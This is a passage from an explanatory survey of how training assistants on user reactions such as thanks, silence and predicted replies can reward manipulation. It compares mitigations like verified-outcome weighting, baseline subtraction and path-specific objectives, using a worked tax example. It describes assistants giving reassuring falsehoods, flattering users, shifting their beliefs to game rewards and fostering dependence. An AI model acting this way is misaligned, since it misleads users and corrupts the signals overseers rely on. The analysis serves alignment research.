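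The judge has no outside source for some claims, such as a user's statement that she is vegan or has already seen a film. The user's report is then usually the best evidence, and the judge can use it to assess the assistant's later messages without blaming the assistant for not having known earlier.

### Putting a verified outcome first

For some tasks, developers can check the result itself. FACA does this and limits how much the user's reactions affect the score by giving them a weight of at most 0.5. Zhao and colleagues say this keeps the outcome dominant in aggregate, "reducing, but not eliminating" the risk of reward hacking.

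If both parts used the same scale, weights of 1 and 0.5 would correspond to a w of one third. Suppose a tax official could check the suit answers before training, giving the honest one a quality of 1 and the reassuring one a quality of 0. The honest answer would then score 0.77 and the reassuring one 0.30. But with the original judge's ratings of 0.8 and 0.5, the two answers tie at the same w. The limit therefore protects much better when someone verifies the outcome than when a judge estimates it.

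FACA limits the weight on the reaction credit, but not the size of that credit after rescaling. Suppose four of eight attempts at a task succeed, so each success gets a credit of +1 and each failure −1. If one attempt gets a positive reaction at some point and the other seven get negative ones, the positive reaction adds a credit of about 2.65 before weighting and 1.32 after. If that attempt fails, the work just before the reaction has a net credit of 0.32, so training makes that work more common.

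One type of extra reward in reinforcement learning never changes which policy is best. Zhao and colleagues note that FACA's reaction credit is not of this type. A policy that is good at getting agreement could therefore score higher than one that is slightly better at the task.

A stricter rule would count reactions only among attempts that pass the final check. A user's thanks could then help the judge choose between correct answers, without giving a wrong answer any credit. This might remove much of FACA's benefit on hard tasks, where every attempt fails and the reactions are the only sign of progress. The rule would still reward an assistant for complimenting the designer's taste after answering correctly.

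### Adjusting for generous and silent users

Some people thank an assistant for almost anything, and most people give no feedback at all. Two papers from March 2026 correct for these differences between users, although neither was designed to prevent manipulation.

Hao, Mehri and colleagues (2026), in *User Preference Modeling for Conversational LLM Agents*, describe an assistant that remembers users' preferences and learns which memories to retrieve. It scores each of the user's messages by keywords. Words such as "thanks" and "continue" add up to 1 point, while "incorrect" and "redo" subtract 1. The system then subtracts a running average of that user's scores:

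learning signal = g × (r − b)

Here r is the score for the latest message and b is the user's average. The factor g, between 0 and 1, is a guess at how much the retrieved memories caused the reaction. For example, after a strong complaint, g is 0.9 if the system had retrieved nothing relevant to the request, but only 0.2 if it had retrieved something closely related, because something else then probably caused the complaint.

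Hao and colleagues subtract the average to reduce random variation in learning. In a training method for assistants, this would also stop an answer from getting extra credit because a generous person received it. But the answer would still get credit for thanks that it produced itself. Suppose the designer's usual chance of thanks is 0.6. Subtracting it gives 0.9 − 0.6 = 0.3 for the reassuring answer and 0.3 − 0.6 = −0.3 for the honest one. The reassuring answer still scores 0.6 higher, because the same number is subtracted from both.

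A running average can even make honesty look worse. If months of reassurance from the assistant have raised the designer's average to 0.9, another reassuring answer scores 0 and an honest one scores −0.6. The assistant in Hao and colleagues' system is less able to exploit this, because their method updates only a short numerical description of each user, not the language model.

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment*, correct for silence. They study feedback such as copying an answer, which happens only if the user likes the answer and is inclined to act:

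feedback = preference × action

Each term is 1 or 0. A user who doesn't copy an answer may have disliked it, or may have liked it without needing a copy. If y is the chance that the user likes the answer and t is the chance that they would act, then

P(liked it, given no feedback) = y(1 − t) / (1 − yt)

Suppose people like 60% of answers to both factual questions and casual chat. If 80% would copy a factual answer they liked, there is only a 23% chance that a silent user liked the answer. If only 10% would copy a casual reply they liked, that chance is 57%. Treating all silence as dislike would therefore underrate casual replies. Wang and colleagues train one model to estimate preference and another to estimate how likely users are to act, and prove that the result is unbiased if the estimated probabilities are correct. They tested the method on three existing sets of ratings and simulated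 which users would respond.

This correction estimates what the user preferred, not whether the answer was good for her. If the designer preferred version B because she believed it, a perfect correction would accurately show that she preferred B.

The correction can also make the suit problem worse. When the chances of thanks were 0.01 and 0.03, reassurance won only if w was above about 0.94. If one pleased user in thirty says thanks, the corrected chances are 0.3 and 0.9, and reassurance again wins whenever w is above one third.

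Correcting for silence might help with simpler tricks. Meta's chatbot learned to say goodbye because people often give a heart as they leave. If the model of users' actions attributed the extra hearts to leaving, goodbyes would no longer raise the reward. But the logs contain only the product of preference and action, so the correction could just as easily attribute the hearts to people liking the goodbye.

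### Scoring the reaction of a stand-in user

A developer can also ignore the designer's actual reaction and score a predicted one. *Aligning Language Models Using Follow-up Likelihood as Reward Signal* (2024) introduces a method called follow-up likelihood as reward (FLR), in which a language model stands in for the user. The model reads the conversation and the assistant's answer, then calculates how likely the user would be to write certain replies next. The score is

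average log P(positive reply) − average log P(negative reply)

The researchers wrote ten positive and ten negative replies for each of three qualities: whether the assistant understood the user, was engaging, and followed instructions. One pair is "That makes perfect sense!" and "That makes no sense!" If the positive replies for a quality have an average log probability of −14 and the negative ones −17, the answer scores 3 for that quality. The final score is the average of the three scores.

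With Llama-3-8B-Instruct as the stand-in, FLR picked the preferred answer 66.4% of the time across eight benchmarks. Choosing the answer that the same model was more likely to write was right 56.3% of the time. The best conventional reward model reached 76.3% across seven of the eight benchmarks. Praise alone was a poor guide, since FLR's accuracy fell to 54.7% without the negative replies. It also fell, to 57.5%, without the positive ones, so the method depends on comparing the two.

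The researchers also used FLR to score answers from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, then trained the model to prefer the higher-scoring ones. Its length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 rose from 28.7% to 33.2%. They didn't test how the trained model affected users' beliefs or feelings.

Under FLR, the assistant can't gain by changing the designer's own next reply, because the score doesn't use that reply. But the stand-in predicts how people usually react, and people are usually pleased to hear that they can deduct a suit, so Version B could still score well. The stand-in also reads the earlier conversation, so a compliment that put the designer in a good mood two turns ago could raise the predicted praise for the next answer.

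A better-informed stand-in might help. The researchers took 100,000 examples of evaluators' feedback on answers, had GPT-3.5 rewrite the feedback in the first person, and trained the stand-in to predict it. Accuracy rose to 71.0%. A stand-in trained this way is closer to a user who knows what a good evaluator knows, and such a user would not thank the assistant for version B. But accuracy may have risen because more training made the model better at comparing answers, and an evaluator who didn't know the tax rule would pass on the same ignorance.

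### Holding the user's state fixed

A predicted reaction can still include the message's effect on the user's beliefs. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, propose a way to leave that effect out of the reward. They call part of the world *delicate* when it is hard to write a good reward for it and easy to do harm by deliberately influencing it. Political beliefs are one of their examples. Training then rewards an action for all its effects except those it has by changing the delicate part.

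To calculate this reward, the developer chooses a default action and works out what the delicate state would have been after it. In symbols, the reward for an action a is

U(a, Z_default)

where Z_default is the delicate state after the default action and U is the utility. In the social media example that Everitt and colleagues use, this could mean estimating how often people would click on political posts if they had the opinions they would hold after seeing only apolitical ones. A recommender trained on that estimate would gain nothing by changing people's opinions.

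Farquhar, Carey and Everitt illustrate the idea with an agent that wants to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long path earns 1 point. The short path earns 10, but a person is standing on it, and the agent would have to push them into a river to get through. An ordinary agent pushes the person. An agent trained with the person's position held fixed takes the long path, because the short one earns nothing while it is blocked. If the person falls in by accident, this agent takes the short path. It responds to changes in the delicate state, which here is the person's position, but has no reason to cause them.

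For the suit question, the default message might be "I'll look into it." After reading that, the designer still doesn't know the rule and still hopes for a yes. The developer estimates how the designer would react to each real answer if it left her in that state, neither disappointed nor convinced of anything. Her reaction would then depend more on whether the answer is clear and gives reasons. Suppose the chance of thanks becomes 0.6 for the honest answer and 0.5 for the reassuring one.

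| Answer | Quality | Chance of thanks with state fixed | Score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Honest | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.8 − 0.2w |
| Reassuring | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Honesty now scores higher at every w, even when reactions make up the whole score (0.6 to 0.5). This result depends on the invented numbers, because a well-written wrong answer might earn more thanks than a clumsy correct one, even from someone it hadn't convinced. Holding the state fixed removes the reward for changing what the designer believes and feels, but the judge still has to recognize a good answer.

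The default need not be a single message. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt suggest three ways to estimate the user's state:

| What the developer holds fixed | What this could mean for the designer |
| --- | --- |
| The state after a trusted default policy | Her beliefs and mood after talking to a plain, well-tested assistant |
| The state expected from a simple rule | Her original state, with a little more tiredness after each message |
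| The starting state | Her beliefs and mood before the conversation |

If any of these estimates depends on the message that the developer is scoring, even indirectly, the incentive to influence the user returns. An example of the last approach is rewarding a recommender for the clicks predicted from users' original opinions.

The researchers tested all three in the simulated news service from Krueger and colleagues, treating readers' preferences as delicate. Preferences drifted more slowly than under ordinary training, the recommendations were about as accurate, and training took less than 15% longer. Preferences still drifted because simulated readers always became more interested in whatever they saw, so even a recommender that chose articles at random caused some drift.

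Farquhar, Carey and Everitt therefore add the condition that the delicate state be stable, meaning that actions not aimed at it rarely damage it. They think political preferences may be fairly stable, since people already face influence from many directions. The designer's belief about her suit is probably not stable. She has no other source in the conversation, so version B will mislead her whatever the assistant's reason for writing it.

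The method is also hard to apply in practice because it requires the reaction of a user who has read an answer without being affected by it, which nobody can observe in a real person. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt explain that effects over several steps can be calculated in a simulation but can't be identified from experiments without further assumptions. They also note that beliefs and other psychological states are hard to observe. Their simulation contained no language, and applying the method to an assistant would need a simulated user whose state the developer can set and hold fixed.

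### Frozen models and changing users

Freezing a simulator's weights doesn't hold its state fixed. Phan and colleagues freeze their simulator, MIMESIS, before they use it to train an assistant. At each turn, the probability of its next message still depends on everything written so far:

next user message ~ u(task, history, latest assistant message)

The function u stays the same as the history grows. If the assistant insists for five rounds that suits are deductible, the simulator's input contains that claim five times, and its next reply may accept it. We should expect this often with language models, since those Kim and Khashabi tested adopted a conflicting answer in more than half of conversations. Phan and colleagues didn't measure how easily an assistant could persuade their simulator.

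A more realistic user simulator may not keep a judge from rewarding influence on the user. Real people can be misled, so a simulator that imitates them well would probably be misled too. A simulator meant to hold the user's state fixed has to be unrealistic in that respect. There is still good reason to train an assistant with a realistic simulator. A set of customer-service tasks was about as hard with simulators built to imitate people as with real users, with success rates within 10.3 percentage points. Unmodified general-purpose models were off by at least 14.9 points.

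A developer could start a fresh copy of the simulator for every answer and give it only the designer's original beliefs and the latest question and answer. This would prevent persuasion from building up over several rounds, although the latest answer could still persuade the simulator. Each copy would also lack much of the context needed for sensible later replies, such as a budget the designer mentioned earlier.

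The other problem is where the user model's predictions come from. In *Discovering Agents*, Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) return to the proposal to reward a recommender for clicks predicted from users' original opinions. They argue that whether this removes the incentive to influence users depends on how developers built the predictor.

Developers usually train such a predictor on past clicks, which came from people whom earlier posts had already influenced. If people had reacted differently to polarizing posts, perhaps by losing interest in politics, the click data would have been different, the predictor would have learned something else, and the recommender would have chosen other posts. The recommender's choices therefore adapt to how posts influence people. According to Kenton and colleagues, this adaptation makes the influence goal-directed and not a side effect. They mention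 path-specific objectives, a different procedure that the original proposal probably had in mind.

The same thing can happen with the designer. If a developer trains the stand-in on logs where people thanked the assistant for reassuring answers, the stand-in learns that reassurance earns thanks. Starting it in her original state doesn't help, because its idea of how a person in that state replies already includes the effect of being convinced. Let p be the share of the training replies that come from users whose state the assistant's answer had changed, and suppose the predictions are a simple mixture. The predicted chance of thanks is then 0.5 + 0.4p for the reassuring answer and 0.6 − 0.3p for the honest one. Reassurance wins when

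w > 0.3 / (0.2 + 0.7p)

Reassurance never wins when p is 0. Once p is above one seventh, it can win if w is high enough. The threshold for w is about 0.55 at p = 0.5 and back to one third at p = 1. Retraining the stand-in on new conversations makes the problem worse if the assistant has become better at convincing people in the meantime.

Kenton and colleagues conclude that an analysis of incentives from a diagram is reliable only if the rules behind the other variables don't depend on each other in this way. In the diagram of the suit conversation, a missing arrow from the designer's state to the score is therefore reassuring only if the developer also knows what data the judge and any user model learned from.

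### Credit for teaching and comfort

Holding the user's state fixed seems to penalize assistants for changes the user wants. A tutor is meant to change what a student understands, and someone who asks for help during a panic attack wants to feel different afterwards. If the score ignores these changes, an explanation gets no extra credit when the student replies "Oh, now I get it!" instead of staying confused.

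One answer is that the assistant loses only the credit that comes through the user's reaction, because the judge can still give a clear and correct explanation a high quality score. This works fairly well for the suit question, where the judge can see from the text that the list of deductible costs is useful. It works less well for teaching, because an explanation that looks clear to an expert may confuse a beginner, and the beginner's reply may be the only sign of that confusion.

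A developer can also hold only part of the state fixed. In their news simulation, Farquhar, Carey and Everitt treated readers' preferences as delicate but not their loyalty to the service, because they thought a service may fairly earn loyalty by being good. A developer of a tutoring assistant might similarly let the student's understanding count while holding her mood and her trust in the assistant fixed. The researchers call the choice of what is delicate a complicated ethical decision. The parts are also hard to separate. A student who trusts the assistant more will believe more of what it tells her, and a service can gain loyalty by misleading people as well as by helping them.

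For teaching, the most convincing answer is to measure the change in the student directly. The student can answer new questions that have known answers, and the judge can credit the assistant for her results but not for her thanks. The credit then depends on a verified outcome again, and the test distinguishes a student who understands from one who only thinks she does.

Comfort has no equivalent test. A person who asks for help calming down wants to feel calmer, so refusing all credit for that would make the assistant worse at something useful. A developer could give credit only when the user asked for comfort and the message passes a separate check for false or harmful content. That would exclude a soothing lie about the designer's tax bill, but it would still reward an assistant for making a lonely person feel better in ways that keep them dependent on it.

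### The methods compared

| Method | What it weakens | Evidence | How it fails |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tell the judge to ignore thanks and mood | The effect of the reply's tone on the score | No direct test found | The judge may not fully comply, and acceptance of a false claim can still raise the score |
| Check the user's claims | The effect of the rest of the reply on the score | Corrections help to repair answers, but no training test found | The assistant gains if users stay silent, and some claims have no outside source |
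| Limit reactions beneath a verified outcome | The size of the reply's effect on the score | Better task success with simulated users | Reactions decide when outcomes tie, and many conversations have no outcome to check |
| Subtract a user's usual approval | Differences between generous and critical users | Used to steady learning, not tested against manipulation | Thanks that the answer produced remain |
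| Correct for silent users | Differences in who gives feedback | Tested with simulated feedback | It recovers the user's preference, including one based on a false belief |
| Score a stand-in user's likely reaction | The effect of the real user's next reply on the score | Moderate accuracy on preference benchmarks | The stand-in may like the same wrong answers |
| Hold the user's state fixed | The effect of the user's changed state on the score | Slower drift in a simulated news service | It needs a reaction nobody can observe, and a user model trained on influenced people restores the incentive |
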